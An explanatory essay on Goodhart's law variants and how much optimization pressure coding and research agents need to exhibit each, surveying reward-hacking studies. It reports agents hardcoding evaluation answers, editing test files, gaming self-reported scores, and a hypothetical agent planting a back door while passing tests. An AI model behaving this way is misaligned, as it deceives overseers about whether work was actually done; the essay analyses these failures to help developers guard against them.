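# Which forms of Goodhart's law AI agents show, and how much optimization each form needs

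## The four variants of Goodhart's law and how agents are graded

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they optimize the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1969 to 1985. Critics of exam and hospital targets later borrowed the idea from monetary policy. AI researchers now use it to explain why a program told to make software tests pass will sometimes rewrite the tests.

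### From monetary targets to goals and proxies

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), Goodhart called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". He and his colleague Andrew Crockett had tried to show that the demand for money was predictable, but the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973 defeated the attempt, according to Central Banking's profile of him, *Lifetime achievement*. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975 he generalized the lesson, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, credits his paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*,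 calls it "a throwaway line in a speech".

The best-known version of the law is a later one by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more exact about what breaks down, which is a correlation observed before anyone put pressure on it.

Goodhart's law can be applied outside economics by separating the goal, which is what a person wants, from the proxy, which is the measurable stand-in that the person or a machine optimizes instead. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the goal as G and the proxy as M (for "metric"). G and M each assign a number to every possible state of the world, and the decision-maker has to act on M because they lack full knowledge of G. In the paper, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization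 makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. For the central bankers of the 1970s, M was a measure of the money supply and G was, roughly, a healthy economy.

### The four variants

The 2018 paper grew out of a blog post. On 30 December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, published *Goodhart Taxonomy*, in which he argued that the law lumps together at least four different mechanisms. He illustrated each with basketball, where height is a handy proxy for skill. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the 2018 paper, repeats his definitions and examples, which come to this:

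- Regressional Goodhart: anyone who selects for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, so the winner is usually less good than its score suggests. Height does help in basketball, but the best player of the day stood only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.
- Extremal Goodhart: situations in which the proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
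- Causal Goodhart: when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal, forcing the proxy up may do nothing for the goal. A person who wishes to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practising basketball.
- Adversarial Goodhart: optimizing a proxy gives others, who have aims of their own, a reason to tie those aims to high proxy values. Aspiring professional players might simply lie about their height.

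The causal example can confuse first-time readers because it swaps the roles, making height the goal and skill the proxy. If height were the proxy, an example would be a coach who puts his team in platform shoes to improve their play.

The variants differ in how much harm they do. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional variant by far the most benign, and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. If it is the only variant present, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. Its true value will fall short of its score, but on average it will beat the options that scored lower. The extremal variant can do more harm because, past some point, more of the proxy can mean less of the goal. The overall correlation may not reveal this in advance. So few people are as tall as Wadlow that one of them could be a very bad player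 without noticeably changing the correlation between height and skill. This is why people expect the extremal variant particularly from strong optimizers, which apply enough optimization pressure to push outcomes well outside the familiar range.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that real cases often mix the variants. Garrabrant considered the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law. This fits Radix UK's account, in which bankers changed how they worked once the authorities made a figure a target.

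### Selection and intervention

The distinction between selection and intervention also matters once the optimizer can act for itself. Selection means choosing among existing outcomes by their proxy value, while intervention means acting on the world to change that value. A scout who measures a thousand people and signs the tallest is selecting, and a coach who puts players in platform shoes to raise their measured height is intervening.

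Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, while causal Goodhart needs an intervention. Under the test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the causal problem disappears if one samples a world where the proxy is high instead of making it high. If a developer runs several algorithms on some test inputs and keeps the one that does best, the choice has no effect on how well the algorithm performs, so causal Goodhart cannot arise, though the other variants can. Manheim and Garrabrant give the opposite case of a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything.

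Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal variant, and that most AI was not acting in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. That was fair at the time, but it does not describe a system that can edit files on a computer where some files determine its score.

### Agents and their graders

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A coding agent starts with a repository (a software project's folder of files) and a task in plain words. The model produces a command, such as one to open a file or run the program. The computer executes the command and returns the output, which the model uses to produce the next command. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), this cycle repeats until the agent finishes or fifteen minutes have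 passed.

The agent's work then has to be graded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as any logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. A grader can be a script, a second model with a list of criteria, or a person. For code, it is usually a script that runs tests, because software is easy to check by running it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that passed before.

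In the terms above, M is the test results and G is software that does what its users need. Anthropic warns that human review remains crucial even where automated tests confirm that code works, since tests may not cover the wider requirements of a system. A grader can also fail an agent that served the user well. On a benchmark task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but Anthropic reports that the grader failed it.

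Whether the agent can access the tests matters. Developers may let it see some tests while it works (visible tests) and keep others back to check the result (held-out tests). Visible tests give the agent useful feedback and show it exactly what it has to satisfy. Thaman notes that SWE-bench places test files in a workspace the agent can access.

A research agent here means one that runs experiments to improve a number. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized a minimal version under the name autoresearch. The agent gets a dataset, an evaluation script and one file it may edit, and it keeps a change only if the score improves. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop on a problem from their own application, which checks people's memorization of the Quran. The agent had to write a program that works out which verses appear in a noisy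 speech transcript and where each verse begins and ends. The score added up three kinds of error, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0. Each run lasted at most thirty experiments or one hour, and the agent could read the scoring script but not change it.

Askarbekuly and colleagues gave the task to two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, three times each. Codex reached scores about ten times better, but each of its programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into it, mostly memorized answers to particular rows of the evaluation data. Claude Code's programs contained none. The developers had created this opportunity by accident, because they neglected to hold any data back in that first study.

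### Reward hacking

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well on the grader without doing the intended task. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it, but people now use "reward hacking" for ordinary evaluations too. Thaman uses the term only for exploits that target the reward or the measuring mechanism, and treats reward hacking as closely related to specification gaming, a broader phenomenon.

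Specification gaming is the broader term for any behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around sixty examples, most of them from before language-model agents existed. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues attributed such results to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

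Papers on reward hacking tend to cite Goodhart's law as if it were one thing. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), for example, describes the many ways trained systems exploit their rewards as a single failure mode "unified under Goodhart's Law". Researchers who do subdivide the field mostly classify cases by what the agent did. Thaman's benchmark has six categories, including reading leaked answers, tampering with the grader and forging intermediate files. Such a list is practical for detecting cheating, but it doesn't explain why the score diverged from the goal, which Garrabrant's variants describe.

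### One bug, four failures

A small example makes the difference concrete. It borrows its bug from a sample task in Anthropic's guide: a website lets people log in with the password field left empty. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The grader is a test suite, which includes one test that an empty password fails, another that a missing password fails, and all the older tests of the login page. The goal is a site that keeps out everyone without the right password and otherwise works as before. The repair could go wrong in at least these ways:

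- Regressional: the agent makes twenty attempts and the developer keeps the one that passes the most tests, which owes part of its lead to luck, because its flaws happen to lie where no test looks.
- Extremal: a search through millions of candidate programs for the very highest score ends at a bizarre one, far from anything a programmer would write, where passing more tests no longer goes with better code.
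- Causal: the agent edits the test file so that the tests pass whatever the login page does.
- Adversarial: the agent wants access to the site for purposes of its own and, knowing that the tests decide which code goes live, writes a fix that passes them all and leaves a back door.

The last two variants are less distinct than they appear in the list. Manheim and Garrabrant count a teacher who alters grades as a causal case only if the teacher is pursuing the goal. If the teacher is responding to someone else's targets, they classify it differently. An agent that edits tests could be either kind of case.

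Distinguishing the variants is useful in practice because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Tests that follow the goal more closely reduce the regressional error. For the extremal variant, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends settling for a high score short of the most extreme ones. Locking the test file would stop the causal failure in the example but would not affect the back door. For the adversarial variant, Garrabrant suggested little beyond keeping the proxy secret, which he did not expect to work against a very capable opponent. To choose among these precautions, a developer needs to know which variants today's coding and research agents show, and whether the extremal one has appeared yet.

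## What counts as weak or strong optimization

People expect extremal Goodhart from strong optimizers, so looking for it in agents requires a way to tell strong optimization from weak. Optimization pressure is how far a process shifts outcomes towards high proxy values, compared with what would have happened without the process. An agent that passes every test may therefore be under heavy pressure or none, depending on how often the same model would have passed without the optimization.

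### Measuring pressure in nats

The usual yardstick is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far an optimized distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. Write P(y) for the probability that a model produces the output y before optimization, and Q(y) for the probability afterwards. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define the divergence as

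KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln [Q(y) / P(y)] over outputs y drawn from Q.

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If optimization changes nothing, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. If a developer throws away the worse half of a model's outputs, each remaining output becomes twice as likely, and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At ten nats, a typical output is about 22,000 times as likely as originally.

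The simplest way to optimize a model's output is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n attempts and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The standard formula for its divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive it, let an output's rank u be the fraction of the model's outputs that it outscores. A single attempt is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n attempts ranks below u only if all n attempts do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The probability density of the best attempt's rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 before selection. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the best attempt's possible ranks, weighted by the same density, gives ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, which is −1/n.

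The formula gives about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Going from 1,000 attempts to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats, so sampling is an inefficient way to apply strong pressure.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As the number of attempts increases, the formula's value grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 because selection can at most make the good output certain. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that n attempts will hardly ever repeat one.

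Programs are long enough to meet that condition, but their scores often tie. If a grader returns only pass or fail, and half of a model's attempts pass, best-of-n can only discard the failing half. The optimization pressure then can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large n is, so even a thousand attempts at an easy task apply very little optimization.

A second caution is that KL can mislead when used to compare amounts of optimization across methods, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized language models against a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences and used as a proxy for them. They used both best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000, and reinforcement learning. KL gave clean trends within each method, but reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect.

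The mismatch has two causes. Some changes to a model are unrelated to the reward, so they increase the KL divergence without raising the score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of optimization, and the two methods looked much more alike when compared that way. The proxy score is less useful for coding agents, because a test score cannot rise once all the tests pass.

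### Rare exploits and quantilizers

When a developer is worried about one outcome, such as an attempt that edits the tests, the exploit's base rate is more useful than KL, which describes a whole distribution. The base rate is how often the model would produce the exploit before any further optimization. An idea by Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI in 2015, shows how far optimization can raise the exploit's frequency above that rate.

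Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. According to MIRI's summary of her paper, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It sorts the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

This procedure makes every action in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as before and rules out all the others. An outcome with base rate p can therefore rise to at most p/q, and only if it lies wholly within the top fraction. For the same reason, expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best strategy among those that respect this limit. Its divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q) nats when no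 scores tie, which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.6 for q = 0.01.

A similar bound applies to best-of-n sampling, with n in place of 1/q, because an exploit can be selected only if it appears among the n attempts. Suppose that an exploit has a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and always gets the top score. Best-of-100 sampling selects it if it appears at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, just under the bound of 10%. Raising that probability to 99% would take about 4,600 attempts. To make the exploit certain, an optimizer has to make it a thousand times as likely, which takes ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of optimization. Raising it to half of all outputs takes only 2.8 nats if nothing else about the outputs changes.

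The answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate of the exploit | Selected in best-of-4 | Selected in best-of-100 | Selected in best-of-1,000 | Nats needed to make it certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 9.5% | 63% | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 13.8 |

All of this assumes that the exploit scores higher than any honest solution. Under a pass-or-fail grader, an exploit and an honest solution that both pass get the same score, so the share of passing attempts that are exploits depends on how hard the task is. If half of the attempts solve the task honestly, an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 makes up about 1 in 500 of the passing attempts, and drawing more attempts does not change that share. If honest solutions are as rare as the exploit, half of the passing attempts are exploits. Selection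 by tests is therefore most likely to promote cheating on tasks that the model rarely solves honestly.

The quantilizer's protection depends on the quality of its base distribution, a limit that MIRI acknowledges. If exploits are already common among ordinary actions, a bound of p/q gives very little protection.

### Where the pressure comes from

Training changes the base rate of exploits. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the reward often comes from tests, and some wrong solutions pass them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that such a solution earns more reward than it deserves, so training reinforces the behaviour behind it. This happens whether the solution passed because the tests were thin or because the agent exploited a leak, for example by fetching the reference solution from the internet. If training raises the rate of an exploit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,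 a developer who then draws only four attempts will end up with it about a third of the time.

What a model learned earlier can matter too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) models two ways a coding model can learn of a loophole: through a description in its prompt, or through fine-tuning on synthetic documents with facts about the test environment, before any reinforcement learning on code. An evaluator with a known loophole provides the reward in these runs. A strict evaluator also scores the results but doesn't affect training, so the gap between the two pass rates indicates how far the exploit has spread.

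After training, developers may optimize further by sampling several attempts, as in the table. An agent can also search within a task. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes how research agents do this. Some split a run into branches and keep the best one. AIRA₂ maintains a population of candidate experiments and uses evolutionary selection to choose among them, while the Automated Alignment Researcher repeatedly adjusts its work to raise a single score. Systems can also carry results from one run into the next, so the search need not start from scratch.

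Small choices within a task add up quickly. Suppose that at each of thirty turns a selector picks the better of two proposed actions. Each choice adds at most 0.19 nats, but the thirty together can reach 5.8, nearly as much as choosing the best of a thousand complete attempts. They require only sixty proposed actions. Beirami and colleagues make a similar point about selecting text block by block, which generally needs an n about ten times smaller than choosing among complete responses for a similar trade-off between reward and divergence.

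Repetition also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. An agent that picks from the top half of its options at each of thirty turns can make a particular sequence of actions about a billion (2³⁰) times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. But more selection doesn't necessarily produce more cheating. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested selection at each turn and found reward hacking rare both with and without it. The selector favoured actions that seemed to make progress, so it selected for passing the tests only indirectly.

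Developers also apply optimization pressure when they compare models, prompts or agent designs on a benchmark and keep the best one. Choosing the best of twenty designs applies at most 2.0 nats of optimization, measured over designs instead of outputs. This selection isn't visible in any single run. Akhbari notes that some systems now do it themselves, by rewriting the software around the model and keeping the changes that raise a benchmark score.

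Methods differ so much in how they use KL that adding the nats from training to those from sampling would not give a meaningful total. Calling an agent weakly optimizing therefore requires naming the proxy, the method and the starting point. Best-of-4 sampling by visible tests is weak optimization when measured from the released model, since it adds no more than 0.64 nats, but the total shift could be very large when measured from the same model before its reinforcement learning.

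### Do the variants need different amounts of pressure?

*The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, which Garrabrant later replaced with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, put the regressional effect at level 1, the extremal at level 2 and the adversarial at level 3, and had no causal variant. A later version of this ordering adds the causal variant between the regressional and the extremal. The claim is that the variants tend to appear in that order as optimization gets stronger. If this were right, one could estimate how strongly an agent is optimizing from the way it fails, but whether it is right depends on what each variant requires.

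Any amount of selection on the proxy can produce regressional Goodhart. If the proxy is the goal plus random error, even picking the better-scoring of two attempts favours attempts with lucky errors. In a simple model that Gao and colleagues use, where the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the goal does, half of any gain in score is error, whether the optimization is 0.2 nats or ten. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that this should count as Goodhart's law.

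Extremal Goodhart does have a threshold, because the pressure must be enough to leave the range in which people observed the correlation. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which the proxy is a whole number chosen at random from 0 to 1,000, and the goal equals the proxy except at 1,000, where it drops to 0. That one bad point hardly affects the overall correlation. Its base rate is about 1 in 1,000, so the earlier arithmetic applies. With a single draw, the goal averages about 500. Choosing the highest proxy from thirty draws raises that average to about 940, but it falls to about 895 with a hundred draws and below 370 with a thousand, because by then the search usually ends on the bad point.

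The amount of optimization needed depends on how rare cases outside the familiar range are, and on whether the proxy fails there. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that if proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution, the extremal effect does not occur, however hard one optimizes. In real tasks, the point at which the proxy fails is usually unknown. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) maintains that nobody can locate it in advance and argues, partly for this reason, for limiting how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also means that a count of nats alone cannot show that an agent has passed that point.

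Causal Goodhart requires the power to intervene, which an agent can't gain just by making more attempts. An agent with write access to the test file can make the tests pass on its first attempt, before any selection has taken place. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the causal variant, unlike the regressional and extremal ones, can occur even when the optimizer perfectly understands how the metric relates to the goal, because its own action changes that relationship.

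Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that has its own aims and anticipates the metric. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a programmer whose employer rewards lines of code, and who writes a script to generate useless ones so that he can slack off. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent selects on its own metric after seeing the regulator's. Even weak selection by the agent can make the regulator's later selection serve the agent's goal.

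Regressional and extremal Goodhart depend on the amount of optimization pressure, but causal Goodhart depends on what the agent has access to, and adversarial Goodhart on someone else's aims and knowledge. Developers can vary these separately, for example by removing write access to the tests without changing the number of attempts. Akhbari's vocabulary also separates the operations an agent may use from the policy that directs its search. Gao and colleagues applied about ten nats of selection and still expected no adversarial effects, because their models were not capable of adversarial strategies.

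Defenders of the ranking can reply that strong optimization tends to bring access and knowledge. Training that rewards passing tests may also teach a model how test files work, and selection then amplifies what the model has learned. Sampling would otherwise avoid the causal problem, but it doesn't when the samples are agent runs, because some of those runs may contain interventions. Runs that edit the tests then occur at some base rate, and choosing by score favors them, as in the table. Strong selection also helps adversaries, because they need to tie their aims to the proxy only at its extreme values.

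In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed proxy for good outcomes. They set out conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and only a highly competent agent causes disaster. For example, a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted if it acted at random, let alone cause a blackout. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

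In this argument, however, capability means more than optimization pressure. The dangerous agent has a powerful search, but it also knows its environment and is free to choose whichever available policy scores best there. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that more capable agents can fail in more ways, but the ranking does fail at the causal and adversarial variants if it is read as a claim about optimization pressure alone. For example, an agent that can write to its test file and edits it at a base rate of 1 in 10 attempts needs no further selection to do so, and those edits don't show that it is anywhere near the extremal threshold.

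## Regressional Goodhart: selecting partly for noise

Picking an agent's highest-scoring attempt can produce regressional Goodhart even if the agent solves every task honestly and never tampers with its grader.

### How a gain divides between goal and noise

Suppose that an attempt's score is its true value plus an error unrelated to that value, so that M = G + noise. Gao and colleagues give the expected true value of an attempt with score m, which in the notation used here is

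E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(noise)].

E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The formula is exact when both the goal and the noise are normally distributed, and nearly right when the goal is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of an attempt's lead that is real rather than luck.

Suppose each attempt's score is the sum of its true value and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 attempts. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.5. Half of that comes from true value, so the winner's expected true value is 1.25. If the noise has a variance of 3 instead,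 the winner's expected score rises to 3.5, but only a quarter of that comes from true value, so the expected true value falls to about 0.9.

| Attempts | Score, noise variance 1 | Goal, noise variance 1 | Score, noise variance 3 | Goal, noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

In the regressional variant, as the table shows, the score overstates the result by more as the number of attempts grows, but the goal still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues tested for this pattern and found that the true score eventually fell while the proxy score was still rising. They concluded that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions, as heavy-tailed noise can, or another variant was involved.

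### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse, and a research agent can produce it just by reporting its best run. If an agent trains the same model with 16 random seeds, and luck alone makes the results vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best run will beat the average by about 0.9 points. Since the method is the same each time, Var(G) is zero, and anyone who repeats the experiment should expect none of that lead.

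Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction. The loop scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang then scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out questions. When the loop used the same 16 questions throughout, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

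They also tested the fraction in the formula, using runs in which every candidate had also been scored on the held-out questions. They compared the winner's lead over the average candidate in its round on two separate sets of questions. When selection used 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real, depending on the setting. A normal model with the same kind of fraction predicted this share across nine settings with an average error of 0.064.

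The curse also affects established tools such as GEPA, which improves a model's instructions by analysing failures and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, that score rose by 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. These figures do not undermine GEPA's published results, which rest on separate test sets. The real gains were also no smaller with 16 validation questions than with 256. At the larger of two budgets, GEPA built a pool of 91 versions with the small set and 9 with the large one, and the extra search seems to have made up for the noise.

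Hu and Tang studied only instructions, not coding agents. They expect the curse to be larger where an agent's results vary from run to run, because that variation adds noise.

### Research agents that choose by validation score

A machine-learning research agent may build hundreds of models and submit the one that scores best on validation data, which is set aside from training. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, using MLE-bench lite, a set of 22 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. Agents had 24 hours per task and estimated each model's quality by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, scoring on the remaining fifth and rotating through all five parts. The researchers measured success by the medal rate, the share of runs that would have won a Kaggle medal on the hidden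 test data. For AIDE, the leading agent at the time, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising over the 24 hours, while the actual rate levelled off and fell slightly.

To find where the loss occurred, Toledo and colleagues replaced validation scores with test scores at different stages. Using test scores only to pick the final model raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 points across four agents. Using them to guide the search as well raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points in total. For the two agents with the more exploratory search methods, picking the final model by test score recovered the whole loss, so their searches had already found good models that the validation score ranked too low. Counting the best test result among the three models with the highest validation scores added about 10 points.

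These figures probably overstate the loss because the comparison is also subject to the winner's curse. The highest test score among many models partly reflects luck on the test data.

Toledo and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a search adapts to peculiarities of the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with many of the same researchers, points to ordinary noise instead. The researchers first reproduced the decline on 30 Kaggle competitions by letting agents split the data and report scores themselves. The decline disappeared when they fixed the split in advance, hid the answers and scored the models outside the agents' control. The new procedure improved the agents' average position on the Kaggle leaderboards by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. Choosing the final model by the scores that had guided the search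 worked almost as well as choosing by data the search had never used, which suggests the agents had not overfit the search data. Choosing by test score would still have gained about 4 points.

The 13 points cannot all be attributed to noise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that self-scoring also allowed bugs, including one that produced perfect validation scores whatever the data, and they mention agents gaming the scores they reported. Their procedure removed noise, bugs and gaming at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

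*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found hardly any gap between validation and held-out results. Its agents, built on Claude Opus, worked on eight tasks, ranging from census data to image recognition and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. In a variant where the agent learned only whether each model beat the previous best, the gaps on the five classification tasks were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

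The size of the validation set explains much of the contrast with Hu and Tang. For a model that is right 80% of the time, luck moves the measured accuracy by about 10 percentage points (one standard error) on 16 questions, but only by about 0.6 points on 5,000. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples on every task in their main experiments. Their own explanation is that successful strategies are simple. When they gave a fresh agent a strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and no access to the validation data, it matched or came close to the original result in 38 of 41 cases. Both explanations may be right, and experiments with large validation sets cannot separate them.

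### Choosing programs by their tests

In coding, the usual selection is to generate several programs and keep one that passes the visible tests. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, drew 50 programs per task from various models. Among those that passed the visible tests, they kept the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, and then checked it on held-out tests. For a heavily compressed version of the model Qwen3.6-27B, the share of tasks solved was as follows:

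| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen from 50 by visible tests | At least one of the 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.5% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| MBPP+ | 68.9% | 82.5% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.6% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 19.2% | 63.4% | 72.3% |

Held-out accuracy rose with selection on all four benchmarks, as the regressional model predicts. The difference between the last two columns is the accuracy lost to imperfect selection. On BigCodeBench, the procedure chose a wrong program for about 9% of tasks even though a correct one was available.

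The shortfall from imperfect selection can be larger when a model has to write the tests itself. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tested selection among 16 agent attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. With agent-written tests choosing the attempt, one Qwen model solved 33.6% of the problems and another solved 49.0%. With perfect selection from the same attempts, they would have solved 51.4% and 65.6%.

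Errors in tests fit the formula only loosely because they are not independent random noise. If no test covers a certain input, every program that fails on that input benefits. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an incorrect program that passed the whole benchmark suite for a puzzle about removing neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list to maximize a total. The error was found only when an automated checker searched for an input that would reveal it. Galanti and colleagues found the same weakness in model-written tests. Even with 500 programs per task, many correct and incorrect programs had identical test results, so no rule based on those results could have separated them.

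In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) applied this to a developer who keeps sampling until a program passes basic tests. They checked the passing programs against a much larger hidden test suite. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the larger suite, and no number of attempts could remove these. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

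The goal falls here because of which tasks the extra attempts affect, not because selection is stronger. Extra attempts change the result only on tasks where the early attempts failed. Those tasks tend to be harder, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be incorrect. A developer who stops early gives up on the hard tasks and avoids their false passes.

### Why fresh data exposes the noise

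Scoring the winner again on new data gives an unbiased estimate of its true value, because the new noise had no influence on the choice and so averages zero. In the worked example, the winner's score would fall on average from 2.5 to 1.25, and the size of the drop measures the luck in the original score.

Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of an instruction on 64 questions that had played no part in selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. That removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is as large as many real improvements, and confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

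Held-out data stays fresh only while nobody uses it for selection. If a developer compares twenty agents on the set and keeps the best, it has become another validation set.

Scores may fall on new data because the new questions are harder, so a fall does not prove that the earlier scores were partly luck. Bertran and colleagues note that when other researchers rebuilt the test sets of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy dropped noticeably, but most of the improvements on the old sets carried over. An agent that has edited its visible tests will also do worse on held-out ones. The benchmark SpecBench measures the gap between visible and held-out test scores, and some of any such gap may be regressional. Conversely, new tests with the same blind spot as the old ones will not expose it.

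### Whether this counts as Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional variant is just ordinary statistical error. On this view, the relationship between height and basketball skill has not collapsed if height was an imperfect guide from the start and remains just as good a guide among very tall people. The post suggests reserving the term for failures beyond this irreducible error. It concedes that people may underestimate how much two closely correlated quantities diverge at the extremes.

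Manheim and Garrabrant take the opposite view. They call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four forms because it affects anyone who optimizes an inexact measure.

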